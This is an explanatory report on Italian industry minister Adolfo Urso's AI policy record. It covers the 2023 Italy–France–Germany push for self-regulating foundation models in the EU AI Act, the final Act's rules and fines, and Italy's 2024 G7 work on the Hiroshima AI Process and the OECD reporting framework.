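# Adolfo Urso on AI: the EU's foundation-model rules, Italy's 2024 G7 presidency and industrial policy

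## Urso's career, his ministry and his first AI statements, up to early November 2023

Adolfo Urso is an Italian politician and former journalist who has headed the Ministry of Enterprises and Made in Italy (MIMIT) since October 2022. He entered international AI policy a year later by hosting the French and German economy ministers in Rome while the EU was negotiating the AI Act, its law on artificial intelligence. In 2024 he co-chaired the G7's ministerial meeting on industry and technology.

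Urso was born in Padua in 1957 to Sicilian parents. He took a degree in sociology at Sapienza University in Rome and wrote for *Secolo d'Italia*, the newspaper of the neo-fascist Italian Social Movement. In 1994 he entered the Chamber of Deputies for Alleanza Nazionale, the right-wing party that grew out of that movement, and he sat there until 2013 under a series of party labels. Silvio Berlusconi gave him junior government posts, first for foreign trade and later for economic development. He resigned from the last of these in November 2010, when Gianfranco Fini's followers broke with Berlusconi. He joined Giorgia Meloni's Brothers of Italy in 2015 and won a Senate seat in 2018. From June 2021 to October 2022 he chaired COPASIR, the parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services. Meloni then made him a minister.

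### MIMIT and the prime minister's office

The ministry was the old Ministry of Economic Development under a new name. Prima Pagina News' *Urso* (2022) reported an interview in which Urso said the new name put support for productive activities at the centre of government policy, and that anyone who runs a business in Italy today is a hero. The ministry had, however, lost some of its powers under earlier governments, which moved foreign trade to the Foreign Ministry in 2019 and energy to a new environment ministry in 2021, according to Senato della Repubblica e Camera dei deputati's *Disposizioni urgenti in materia di riordino delle attribuzioni dei Ministeri* (2022), a briefing by parliament's research staff.

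The ministry's remaining work was mostly policy for companies. MIMIT's *PIAO 2023-2025* (2023), its three-year plan, describes its task as supporting firms and promoting and protecting the quality, innovation and excellence of Italian products. The ministry had nine directorates-general for this work. The plan dates Urso's term from 14 November 2022, though he took office with the rest of the government on 22 October. The later date probably reflects the ministry's renaming, which came with a decree of 11 November. Elsewhere MIMIT lists its main policy fields as enterprise, communications and market protection.

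Alessio Butti, an undersecretary in the prime minister's office, holds the government's AI brief. Meloni delegated her powers over technological innovation and the digital transition to him on 25 November 2022. Her decree, in the Gazzetta Ufficiale (2022), lists AI, blockchain and quantum technology among the emerging technologies that Butti is to develop and spread. He also represents the Italian government in the European and international forums that set strategy for such technologies, in liaison with the ministries concerned. He needs the agreement of Urso's ministry, MIMIT, to spread technology among firms, but not to spread it among citizens and public offices.

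The division held in practice. Butti's decree created the committee that would help write Italy's new national AI strategy. AgID, the state's digital agency, presented the committee on 9 November 2023 in a press release, *Intelligenza Artificiale* (2023). Butti's department also prepared the AI theme for the G7's digital working group. Butti himself told deputies what the government wanted from the EU's law. In a statement of 20 December 2023, *Audizione Commissioni riunite* (Butti, 2023), he said that the government had favoured clear regulation with an adequate system of sanctions from the start, and that he had confirmed this position in the EU. Italy's AI law of September 2025 left the national strategy with Butti's department, according to a 2026 decree of the prime minister's office (Presidenza del Consiglio dei ministri, 2026).

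Urso speaks on AI as industry minister, and his statements do not necessarily represent the whole government's position. In May 2024 he told a Senate committee that he had contributed to the negotiations and European debates on the AI Act (Senato della Repubblica, *Resoconto stenografico n. 12*, 2024).

Urso was interested in a European industrial policy before he was interested in AI. Presenting his programme to parliament on 6 December 2022, he argued that Europe needed such a policy to meet competition from China and India as well as the United States, according to a summary by the builders' association ANCE, *Linee Programmatiche del Ministero delle Imprese e del Made in Italy* (2022). The government's stock phrase for AI was "human-centred". A February 2023 reply to a Chamber committee used it to describe Italy's part in the Council of Europe's talks on a convention on AI and human rights,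 then cited a recent hearing with Urso (Camera dei deputati, 2023).

### The rules under negotiation in October 2023

A foundation model, such as those behind chatbots, is a large AI model trained on broad data that companies can adapt to many tasks. These models were hard to fit into the AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed in 2021, because the Act classifies AI by the risk of its use. The higher the risk to someone's rights or health, the heavier the obligations, according to the news agency AFP's report in The Peninsula, *Italy, France, Germany back 'innovation-friendly' approach to AI* (2023). A regulator can grade the risk of a program that helps a bank decide on loans, but customers can find many uses for a foundation model, and its developer may know few of them.

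By the autumn the Act was in trilogue, the closing negotiations in which the European Parliament, the Council of member states and the Commission settle a common text. The easier parts were done. DLA Piper's *EU AI Act update* (2023), a law firm's briefing, dates the political agreement on duties for providers and users of high-risk systems, on the bodies that check conformity and on technical standards to July 2023. At the session that began on the evening of 24 October the negotiators also agreed how to tell which systems count as high-risk. They exempted systems that do only accessory work, and Morgan Lewis' *European Trilogue Session on EU AI Act Concludes with Questions Remaining* (2023) lists the four kinds:

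- systems that perform a narrow procedural task
- systems that detect deviations from patterns of decision-making
- systems that do not influence a decision, such as whether to grant a loan
- systems that only improve the quality of work, as a grammar checker does

Foundation models were harder, but a deal seemed close there too. The proposed two-tier approach set basic duties for all foundation models and stricter ones for the most capable, under the supervision of a new AI Office in the Commission. The criteria for the upper tier were still undecided. Spain, which held the Council presidency, had proposed a tiered scheme for models with more than 45 million users, but The Decoder reported that critics thought smaller platforms could be just as risky. Parliament had wanted the same rules for every foundation model. Tech Policy Press' *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI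 Act at Risk* describes how it gave up that plan and accepted tiers, with the stricter rules falling mainly on leading, mostly non-European companies. Agence Europe's *Despite progress on foundation models, negotiations between EU Council and European Parliament* gave 6 December as the date of the round that both sides hoped would be the last.

The G7, which cannot legislate, was working on the same models. Its leaders started the Hiroshima AI Process at their summit on 19 May 2023, under Japan's presidency, and on 30 October agreed eleven guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. According to ANSA's *G7 reaches agreement on AI code of conduct*, the principles cover reducing risks and misuse, looking for vulnerabilities, reporting incidents, spending on cyber security and labelling AI-generated content. The Commission presented the code as an international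 complement to the AI Act's binding rules.

### Rome, 30 October 2023

On the day the G7 published its code, Urso received Robert Habeck, Germany's vice-chancellor and economy minister, and Bruno Le Maire, France's minister of economy and finance, at his ministry in Rome. The three had met once before in this format, in Berlin in June, to discuss critical raw materials. That meeting produced a working group, and in Rome the ministers reviewed its work and again discussed possible common stress tests, stockpiles and joint purchasing. Urso called the Berlin format "a winning formula". The three large economies were to handle AI the same way, agreeing among themselves first and then pressing their case in Brussels. Company representatives from all three countries took part, and Decode39's *Italy strengthens AI efforts with France and Germany* reports that the ministers met them after their own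 talks.

The joint communiqué, which the Italian embassy in Paris published in English under the title *Italia, Germania e Francia rafforzano la cooperazione sull'intelligenza artificiale*, is mostly about industry. In it, the ministers asked the EU to place AI "at the core of its industrial policy". They wanted simpler procedures for projects that span several countries, so that start-ups could join them, and a stronger European venture capital market. They also supported a European consortium that would develop language technologies and foundation models, with easier access to computing power, data, skilled people and testing facilities. To explain why, Le Maire said at the press conference that the United States had invested 50 billion euros in AI the year before, compared with 10 billion by China and five billion by the EU, The Peninsula reported.

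In the common text's short passage on the AI Act, the ministers welcomed progress towards the world's first regulation of AI systems and repeated their commitment to an "innovation-friendly and risk-based approach" that would spare companies unnecessary administrative burdens. They also wanted to cut existing red tape and give firms, particularly small and medium-sized ones, a predictable regulatory environment. The German agency DPA interpreted this as a warning from the three ministers against excessive regulation of AI, in a report carried by Meta.mk as *Europeans to join forces to compete against US and China on AI*.

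Habeck referred explicitly to general-purpose AI in a quotation printed under his own name, but the ministers' joint remarks on regulation use neither that term nor "foundation model". He said he was "closely aligned" with his two colleagues on the need for innovation-friendly regulation of AI, "including general purpose AI", and described the Act's risk-based approach as one in which "rules are established where specific risks arise in application". The trilogue had discussed foundation models six days earlier and the question was still open, so Habeck was taking a position on it. Later accounts of the meeting could easily attribute that position to all three ministers.

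Urso's own quotation was less specific. He said that the ministers had sent "a meaningful message to the EU", that they shared a vision, and that Italy would take up these topics in its G7 presidency while working on national provisions. He also said that a technological revolution needed new ideas and new tools, and that AI policymaking was a priority for Italy and the EU, to be done "hand-in-hand with industry". Agence Europe's *Italy, Germany and France want to put artificial intelligence at heart of* adds that he noted a "unity of commitment" on AI. He did not mention the AI Act by name or say how strict it should be, but he endorsed the common text and let Habeck speak of an alignment that included him.

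### Bletchley Park, 1 November 2023

Two days later Urso was in England for the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park. He represented Italy on the opening day, which had sessions on the misuse of AI models and on what policymakers could do about it. Decode39's *AI, innovation and industry. Urso in London (waiting for Meloni)* also reports that he met the British science minister, George Freeman, on the eve of the summit and was due to see the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, on its margins. Meloni attended separately, on 2 November, and met the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, according to the Presidenza del Consiglio dei ministri's *President Meloni attends AI Safety Summit* (2023).

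Business24 printed long extracts from Urso's speech in Italian, and they are much more definite than his words in Rome. He said countries needed "binding rules on complex systems" to govern AI. He said the rules should ensure a proper analysis, in advance, of risks and ways to mitigate them, establish who is responsible for what among the actors involved, and protect intellectual property and privacy. As examples, he cited the executive order that President Biden had just signed, which obliged developers to share their test results with the authorities, and the law under way in the EU.

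Urso told the summit that complex systems had already shown capabilities that surprised even their developers, and that some scientists were asking how to tell a system that simulates human behaviour from one that is really conscious. He wanted global governance of the sector to keep innovation from concentrating "excessive power in a few private organisations". He called the G7's new code a step in the right direction and said Italy would propose going further as G7 president.

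Not every government at Bletchley welcomed this position. Urso praised Sunak for founding an AI safety institute, but Sunak was in no hurry to legislate. La Voce di New York's *Regolare l'intelligenza artificiale* (2023) quotes Sunak asking, the week before, how anyone could write sensible rules for something not yet understood. Urso drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same lack of understanding, that if developers cannot foresee what their systems will do, someone should be required to check first.

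### Whether the two statements fit together

The statements made in Rome and at Bletchley are compatible as worded. The ministers in Rome welcomed the AI Act but complained about paperwork, and a government can want a binding law that requires little of it. At Bletchley, Urso named the same law as an example of what he was asking for. The two-tier approach then under discussion would have suited both statements, because it would have put the heaviest duties on the makers of the most capable models, who were mostly outside Europe. Most of the burden would have fallen on the few private organisations that worried Urso, and little on Italy's small firms.

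If rules should apply where specific risks arise in use, as Habeck's sentence about application suggests, the duty falls mainly on the bank or hospital that uses a model. But the danger Urso described at Bletchley comes from a system whose own developers have not foreseen what it can do. A company that only buys access to such a model would struggle to discover those capabilities in advance. A useful prior risk analysis would therefore have to bind the developer too, before there is any application to regulate. The term "risk-based", which all three ministers endorsed, is vague enough to cover either view.

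Urso also left his position open. By "complex systems" he probably meant foundation models, given his remark about unexpected capabilities, but he did not say so in the published extracts. He asked for clear responsibilities without assigning them. In one speech he approved of an American executive order, a European regulation and a voluntary code, which differ greatly in what they can make a company do.

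In May 2024 Urso told the Senato della Repubblica committee that Bletchley Park and the Rome meeting, which he misdated to November, were two key phases in the making of the AI Act. This is thin evidence for how he saw the two events when they took place. By May 2024 the European Parliament had passed the Act and he was praising it as historic, so he had every reason to count both as steps towards it.

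The likeliest reading is that Urso wanted both binding law and light burdens on companies, and that up to early November 2023 nobody had made him say which should take priority for developers of foundation models. The joint paper that Italy, France and Germany circulated on 18 November raised that question.

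## The November 2023 joint paper and the AI Act's rules for foundation models

Italy, France and Germany circulated their joint paper on Saturday 18 November 2023, ahead of the trilogue on 6 December. Talks on foundation models had already stalled. On 10 November, French opposition, backed by Germany and Italy, put the whole law at risk, according to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023). After the paper circulated, a parliament official told Euractiv that it was "a declaration of war". Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* called it a U-turn. That description best fits France, which had proposed regulating foundation models regardless of their use in May 2022, when it held the Council presidency, according to TIME's *E.U.’s AI Regulation Could Be Softened After Pushback From Biggest Members*.

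### The text

Italy, France and Germany acknowledged the need for comprehensive regulation in their joint paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act*, and recalled that they had welcomed the Commission's proposal "from the beginning". Their premise was that the Act "regulates the application of AI and not the technology as such", because the risks lie in the applications.

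They therefore wanted to separate models from general-purpose AI systems. GPT-4 is a model, and ChatGPT is a system that OpenAI built on it for people to use. The governments thought that rules for general-purpose systems would fit the risk-based approach. For the models underneath they opposed "un-tested norms" and proposed mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct, which would work as follows:

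1. The developer writes a model card for each foundation model and makes it available. This is the only compulsory element. The card covers how the model works, what it can do and where its limits lie.
2. An AI governance body could draw up guidelines and check the cards.
3. Companies that notice a breach of the code report it to that body, which should make suspected violations public.
4. Nobody pays a penalty at first. If developers repeatedly breach the transparency requirements and leave the reported breaches uncorrected over a set observation period, the EU could create a system of sanctions, after an analysis of the failures and an impact assessment.

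The governments suggested that a model card might include the number of parameters, the intended use, and the results of bias studies and of "red-teaming", in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. They offered these as examples of current industry practice and did not set a minimum.

Germany, France and Italy rejected the two-tier approach in one sentence, without giving a reason. Rinke (2023) reports one for Reuters in *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation*. The governments warned that if the code bound only the large, mostly American providers, the exemption would only appear to help smaller European ones, because customers might trust their security less and go elsewhere.

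The governments pointed to the G7's Hiroshima principles and Article 69 of the draft Act for the content of the codes. Under Article 69, the Commission and the member states were to encourage voluntary codes through which makers of AI systems that are not high-risk could adopt some of the high-risk requirements. The governments were therefore applying a mechanism meant for less dangerous systems to the most capable models. The G7 code was then nineteen days old and no better tested than the norms the governments opposed, although a voluntary code is easier to revise than a regulation.

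### Who spoke for Italy

The joint paper carries no signatures and names no ministry. Reuters reported that Germany's Economy Ministry was in charge of the topic together with the Ministry of Digital Affairs. No comparable report has emerged for Italy. When TIME asked for comment, spokespeople for the German and French missions in Brussels defended the position, but the Italian mission did not respond before publication.

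Butti's department and Urso's ministry are the two obvious Italian candidates for drafting the joint paper. The paper repeats the phrase "unnecessary administrative burdens on Companies that would hinder Europe's ability to innovate", including the capital C, from the Rome communiqué published by the Ambasciata d'Italia a Parigi. Whoever drafted the paper probably had the communiqué, which suggests the economy ministries, though not the Italian one in particular. La Nuova Bussola Quotidiana's *La guerra nel centrodestra per il controllo dei media* describes Urso and Butti as rivals for digital powers, "not without friction", so their responsibilities may not have been clearly divided.

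Urso is not known to have defended self-regulation for foundation models in his own words. His remarks in Rome were too vague to count as a defence, and at Bletchley Park he had called for binding rules. The position in the joint paper is therefore the Italian government's, and Urso's part in it is unknown. That December, Butti told deputies that the government had always wanted sanctions, but a month earlier Italy had backed a proposal that initially included none.

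### Objections and replies

Most critics objected that nothing would compel developers to comply. Brando Benifei, the Italian Social Democrat who was one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, told ANSA that Parliament was "not prepared to accept light self-regulation for the most powerful models". He wanted clear obligations backed by sanctions and saw "no incentive to respect self-imposed rules" in the proposal, according to Briganti (2023), in *Uphill road in negotiations on European AI rules*. He cited OpenAI, whose board had dismissed its chief executive the day before the joint paper appeared. He thought this showed how unstable such companies' governance was. Axel Voss, a German conservative in the Parliament, also called the proposal unacceptable.

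AI experts wrote to the German government on 28 November that if foundation models were left out, "a weakened or failed AI Act would be regarded as a historic failure". Bareis (2023) quotes their letter in *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* and goes further, describing the governments' proposal as lofty principles with no external check or sanctioning mechanism. That overstates the case, since the proposal included a body that could check the model cards and allowed for sanctions later.

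The governments replied that it was too soon. The German mission told TIME that regulating foundation models "too much too early" would hinder innovation, above all at the companies leading the field. This argument has some merit, because the technology was changing faster than the EU could legislate. But the sanctions envisaged for later were also a problem, because they concerned breaches of transparency. A developer who published an honest model card about an unsafe model would have complied in full.

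The dispute over small companies was more even, partly because the two sides had different companies in mind. Habeck had warned in October that very large firms could cope with over-regulation while smaller ones might struggle, and named the German developer Aleph Alpha. The French and German business federations, Medef and BDI, supported the joint paper. According to Don't Spy EU's *Italy sides up with France and Germany against the AI Act*, they wanted only basic transparency duties for model providers and feared that having to reveal how they used protected training data would expose their trade secrets.

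Italian researchers argued instead that small firms would bear the burden if there were no rules for foundation models. In the *Lettera aperta della comunità scientifica per la regolamentazione dei modelli generativi*, an open letter of 26 November 2023, eight days after the joint paper, the Italian Association for Artificial Intelligence and other scientific bodies pointed out that large non-European companies make most of these models, and that European and Italian firms build products on them. Without rules for the companies that make the models, they argued, a small firm would be entirely responsible for complying with the Act while having no control over the model inside its product. The signatories, who included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, considered model cards and voluntary codes insufficient. They asked the Italian government to "continue" working for clear rules.

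The researchers' argument was stronger in Italy's case, because the country had many firms that might use such models but no developer as prominent as those in France and Germany. AI4People's *The AI Act and the defense of the public good* (2023) adds that the European Digital SME Alliance, which represents 45,000 businesses, also advised regulating foundation models. Habeck's worry about smaller developers was another reason for the two-tier approach, which his government opposed.

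The most principled of the replies was technological neutrality, the idea that a law should govern what people do with a technology, whichever technique they use. DOT Europe's *AI Act* (2023), a statement by industry associations, complained that the proposals on general-purpose AI departed from this idea and from risk-based regulation. But experts gathered by the AI Now Institute earlier that year argued that some harm occurs before a model is put to any use, for instance when a developer violates privacy in collecting training data. Neutrality between techniques also does not settle which company in the supply chain should check a model for faults. The International Bar Association's *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act* reports a comparison with telecoms, in which the foundation model is like a wholesale component and every product built on it may inherit its faults.

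Critics also charged that two companies had shaped the position. Bareis wrote that the three governments acted under pressure from Aleph Alpha and France's Mistral AI. TIME reported that Cédric O, a former French digital minister who part-owned and advised Mistral, sat on the French government's committee on generative AI and had warned that the Act could "kill" the company. It also reported that Habeck had shared a panel with Aleph Alpha's founder, Jonas Andrulis, who said that the EU did not need to regulate foundational technology at all. Amnesty International's secretary general, Agnès Callamard, criticized the tech industry more broadly and urged the three countries not to bow to its claims. In ANSA's *France, Germany, Italy must not undermine AI Act* (2023), she calls "innovation versus regulation" a false dichotomy that companies have peddled for years to avoid accountability.

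Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, replied that rules for applications were the only enforceable ones, and the only way to keep American companies from capturing European regulation. The companies and the governments clearly agreed and often met, which is good evidence that the companies had influence in Paris and Berlin. It is weaker evidence that lobbying caused the governments' position, because both openly wanted national AI champions anyway, and it explains little about Italy's position. Don't Spy EU, an Italian-led campaign, asked the Italian government in a letter why Italy should side with two countries protecting their own companies, but no public answer has come to light.

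### The December compromise

TIME reported that on 19 November the Commission offered a softer two-tier scheme, which would add only a non-binding code of conduct for the most powerful models. Parliament's negotiators accepted a code but also wanted basic obligations, and binding rules for models that pose systemic risks, according to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*. On 27 November the Spanish presidency still refused to go beyond codes of conduct, but the deal of 8 December was close to Parliament's offer.

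The Act now imposes duties on every provider of a general-purpose AI model, its legal term for a foundation model, and extra duties on providers of models with systemic risk. The law presumes such a risk when training the model took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* explains that the Commission can change the criteria as technology develops, and that a provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite meeting them.

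| Point | Joint paper, November 2023 | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | One set of rules for all foundation models | Duties for all general-purpose models, with an exemption from some paperwork for open-source ones |
| Most capable models | No separate tier | Extra duties to evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect against cyberattack |
| Documentation | A model card for each model | A technical file for the authorities on request, information for firms that build on the model, and a public summary of training content |
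| Safety tests | Red-teaming results as an example of what a card may contain | Adversarial testing compulsory for models with systemic risk |
| Role of codes | The code is the rule | The Code of Practice is one way to show compliance with the law |
| Supervision | A governance body that "could" check cards | The Commission, through its AI Office |
| Penalties | None at first | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher |

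The three governments did not get what they wanted on the two tiers or on sanctions, but they got part of what they wanted on codes. Under Article 53 of the AI Act, a provider may rely on the Code of Practice to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard. A provider that does not adhere to the code must show by other adequate means that it complies. The joint paper was arguably more demanding than the Act on openness, since its model cards would have been public, whereas the Act's technical documentation goes to the authorities.

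France, backed by Italy and Germany, was still unhappy with the text in January 2024. Briganti (2024), in *EU countries reach agreement on AI*, reports that the 27 ambassadors then approved it unanimously and left the doubts for the implementation phase. Butti, speaking for the government, praised Italy's "decisive contribution".

### A missing test result

Suppose that a developer red-teams a new model, finds that it gives dangerous instructions under pressure, and leaves the results out of its documentation.

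Under the joint paper, the developer may not have done anything wrong. The card had to address "some level" of transparency and security, and red-teaming was only an example, so whether there was a breach would depend on the wording of the code. If the code did require the results, a rival or customer that noticed the gap could report it, and the governance body would publish the suspected breach. This would cause the developer some embarrassment, but it could ignore the body without paying a penalty, because none would exist yet. The EU could create penalties only after further uncorrected breaches, the end of the observation period and an impact assessment, and it would probably need new legislation.

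Under the Act the omission is a breach from the first day, unless the developer's model is open-source and poses no systemic risk, in which case the developer need not keep a technical file. The file must include the testing process and the results of the model's evaluation. If the Commission asks for the file and receives an incomplete one, it can also fine the developer for that, provided the developer acted intentionally or negligently, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The maximum fine is 60 million euros for a company with a turnover of two billion, and 15 million for one with a turnover of 100 million. The latter is 15% of the company's turnover, so the fear for smaller developers had some basis.

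If the model poses a systemic risk, its developer must conduct and document adversarial testing, as Springlex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024) sets out, and then reduce the risks it finds.

### The rules in late 2026

According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Act delayed the Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models by a year, so the Commission has been able to fine them only since 2 August 2026.

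In between, the EU amended the Act. Parliament adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI on 16 June 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The resulting law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), was signed on 8 July and entered into force on 27 July. The Commission's consolidated text of that day shows no change to Article 53, and *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, a briefing by the law firm Steptoe, confirms that the Omnibus neither suspended nor deferred the duties for general-purpose models.

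The digital omnibus mainly postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The legal guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* puts the delay at 16 months for listed uses such as recruitment or credit scoring, which moves them to December 2027, and at 12 months for AI in regulated products such as machinery. Providers of generative systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026 also got more time to label synthetic content, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. This is almost the reverse of what the three governments proposed in 2023. They wanted the EU to regulate applications first and leave models to codes of conduct, but in late 2026 the Commission can fine the makers of models while most of the duties for high-risk applications have yet to take effect.

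### Urso's later accounts of the Act

Urso welcomed the December deal the day after negotiators reached it. In a joint statement, he and Butti called it "a significant step" for AI in the EU and in Italy, according to ANSA's *AI agreement significant step forward say Urso, Butti* (2023). They added that Italy would keep asking for a simple and clear framework that balanced technological progress with ethical principles and citizens' rights. ANSA's report includes no comment from them on foundation models or self-regulation.

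By 14 May 2024 Urso was warmer about the AI Act. According to the transcript of the Senato della Repubblica, he told senators that the EU had made the regulation partly at Italy's urging, called it a watershed and hoped that other countries would copy it. He conceded that it was complex and would take time to apply sensibly, but argued that Europe was setting rules now so that it could compete at once, without having to stop midway and correct its course. Six months earlier his government had argued nearly the opposite about foundation models, saying that Europe would compete better if it did not set untested rules too soon. Urso did not mention the joint paper in his account of the negotiations. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, he again advocated an ethical and regulated European AI, according to Prima Pagina News' *Parigi* (2025).

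Urso made his largest claim on 19 June 2026, at a conference in his ministry. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI* quotes him recalling a meeting of Italy, Germany and France in the same room "in 2024", at which, he said, they were steering the European Commission towards making the AI regulation. The meeting was the Rome trilateral of October 2023. His claim is wrong about where the AI Act came from, because the Commission had proposed it in April 2021, two and a half years before the meeting, and Parliament had adopted its own version in June 2023.

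He may have meant that the three countries influenced the law, which is more defensible. The Commission softened its scheme for foundation models on 19 November, one day after the joint paper and apparently in response to the three countries' resistance. But the concession followed the paper and weeks of pressure in Brussels as well as the meeting in Rome, and Parliament won back binding duties for the most powerful models within three weeks.

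## The 2024 G7 ministerial meetings and the Hiroshima AI Process

Italy took over the G7 presidency in January 2024. Its first ministerial meeting, on 14 and 15 March, covered industry, technology and digital policy. Urso and Butti co-chaired it, dividing the subjects much as they do in the Italian government. Italy's Ministry of Enterprises and Made in Italy set out the programme in *Industry, Tech and Digital Ministers' Meeting* (2024). Urso chaired the first day, in Verona, on AI and quantum technology in industry, supply chains for chips and critical raw materials, undersea cables and satellites, and digital development in poorer countries. Butti chaired the second day, in Trento, on AI in the public sector, digital government and the Hiroshima AI Process.

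G7 digital ministers already met regularly, but Italy's 2024 presidency also revived the meeting of industry ministers. Urso told the Senato della Repubblica committee in May 2024 that his ministry had wanted to bring it back because none had been held since Italy's previous presidency in 2017. He said the ministers had discussed how to continue the work of Japan's presidency and of Bletchley Park while stressing AI's potential to make companies more competitive as well as its risks.

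### What the ministers promised

The ministers adopted a single text for both days, the G7's *Ministerial Declaration* (2024). Most of what it contains on AI is a promise of further work:

- The presidency would produce a report by the end of the year on what helps and hinders companies, especially small ones, in adopting AI. It was to compare national policies and make recommendations.
- A semiconductor contact group would exchange information on research priorities, sustainable manufacturing, the effects of non-market policies and ways to coordinate in a crisis.
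- Italy would go on gathering ideas for an AI Hub for Sustainable Development, with a focus on Africa. This was the presidency's own proposal, and the other members did not commit themselves to it.
- The G7 would take three actions on the Hiroshima AI Process, which the ministers listed in Annex 3.

The first action in Annex 3 was to spread the process's principles and the G7 Code of Conduct to more countries and organisations, through events and an online resource. The second was to develop tools for monitoring how organisations apply the code after voluntarily committing to it. The third was to continue joint projects with the OECD, UNESCO and the Global Partnership on AI on problems such as disinformation.

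Monitoring was the most important of these, because without it nobody could tell whether developers who endorsed the code were following it. The ministers said they wanted to foster accountability and to understand the code's "impact and effectiveness". Monitoring took the G7 further than the code alone, as Urso had promised at Bletchley Park, but it fell short of the binding rules he had called for there.

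### "Full convergence"

According to Reuters' *G7 industry ministers agree to cooperate on AI, supply chains, presidency says* (2024), Urso told reporters after the Verona session that there was "full convergence of countries in aligning the rules", so that AI would develop uniformly across the G7. In their declaration a day later, the ministers recognised that their approaches and policy instruments "may vary across G7 members". Agence Europe (2024) included that point in the opening paragraph of its report.

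The ministers encouraged "interoperability" between their frameworks, which means making different sets of rules work together. For instance, a company might use the same evidence to satisfy two governments. Interoperability is needed only where rules differ, and the declaration contains no request that the other members adopt anything similar to the AI Act, which the European Parliament had approved the day before the Verona meeting.

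Urso spoke before the ministers had adopted the text, and he may have meant only that everyone in Verona favoured bringing the rules closer. But his claim is wrong as a description of what the G7 agreed. The early account of the chip group was also exaggerated. Reuters reported a "permanent working group" that would look at policies for increasing domestic production, but the declaration describes an exchange of information that was to last through Italy's presidency.

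### Urso's meeting in Rome, 10 October 2024

Urso reconvened the industry and technology ministers in Rome seven months later. The meeting produced a chair's summary (G7, 2024), which is Italy's account of the discussion rather than a text the members negotiated.

Italy delivered the report on AI adoption on time. Urso had told senators he wanted it because AI could widen the gaps within economies such as Italy's, Japan's and Germany's if their many small companies were left out. Tech7 (2024), a group of technology industry associations, praised the presidency for collecting industry's views for the report. In Rome the ministers "welcomed" it. The summary does not list its recommendations or record any government's promise to act on them, so the report's effect on small companies is hard to trace.

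The chip group produced more. The ministers endorsed two priorities for joint research before companies compete over products: making chips more energy-efficient and making their manufacture more resilient. They were also to explore exchanges of skilled people in both areas, and they endorsed a mechanism for sharing information in a crisis. Canada, which held the next presidency, expressed "strong interest" in continuing the group in 2025, which suggests that the group was not permanent.

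The AI Hub moved more slowly. After Verona, Italy and the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) announced that they would design it with African countries during 2024. In their press release, which Eco-Business carried as *G7 consensus reached on advancing AI for sustainable development*, Urso said that "we must democratise AI resources" and tied the work to the Mattei Plan, the Italian government's programme for cooperation with Africa. He was franker with the senators about Italy's own interest. He hoped the Hub would be in Italy, preferably alongside a new AI foundation in Turin, and called it a tool of industrial as well as international policy because it would put Italian companies at the centre of an AI network aimed at the developing world. By October the presidency reported "significant progress" on the design and had chosen fields such as agriculture, health, water and energy,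 but the summary gives no site, budget or opening date.

### Butti's meeting in Cernobbio and the OECD reporting framework

Butti met the digital ministers in Cernobbio on 15 October. Their joint statement, the G7's *Ministerial Meeting on Technology and Digital* (2024), lists three finished products that ministers had called for in Trento: a toolkit for using AI in the public sector, a compendium of digital government services and a comparison of digital identity systems. The ministers also discussed a trial of the monitoring tool for the G7 Code of Conduct.

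The tool is a public questionnaire. The G7's digital working group, chaired by Italy, had asked the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, to find a way to monitor the code. Experts from business, universities and civil society contributed to a draft, and 20 organisations from ten countries, not including Italy, tried it out that summer, according to the Italian presidency's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024).

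The OECD launched the reporting framework on 7 February 2025, just before the Paris AI summit. The first version had 39 questions under seven headings (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *The HAIP Reporting Framework*). The questions cover how an organisation identifies risks, how it manages them and secures its systems, what it publishes about those systems, who is responsible for incidents, how it marks AI-generated content, what safety research it funds, and what it does for wider human interests.

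Under the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, an organisation answers every question in a questionnaire and attests that its answers are true to the best of its knowledge. The OECD publishes the answers in full. Organisations that also commit to the code appear under a brand that the Italian presidency had proposed, which the OECD states is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance. The OECD may remove an organisation that fails to report for more than a year, gives false information or acts against its own report. OECD staff check that the organisation is in an eligible country, that it has left no question blank and that its links work, but not whether the answers are right, so someone else would probably have to discover false information or conduct that contradicts a report.

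This is close to the self-regulation that Italy, France and Germany had proposed for foundation models in their joint paper, except that documentation here is voluntary rather than required.

The OECD had published 19 reports by early May 2025 and received 25 over the whole year. On 28 May 2026 it launched a revised questionnaire, with separate questions for organisations that develop models, build applications or only deploy them. Many questions now combine tick-boxes with free text so that readers can compare answers. According to the OECD (2026), more than 50 organisations had pledged to use the new version by then, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI.

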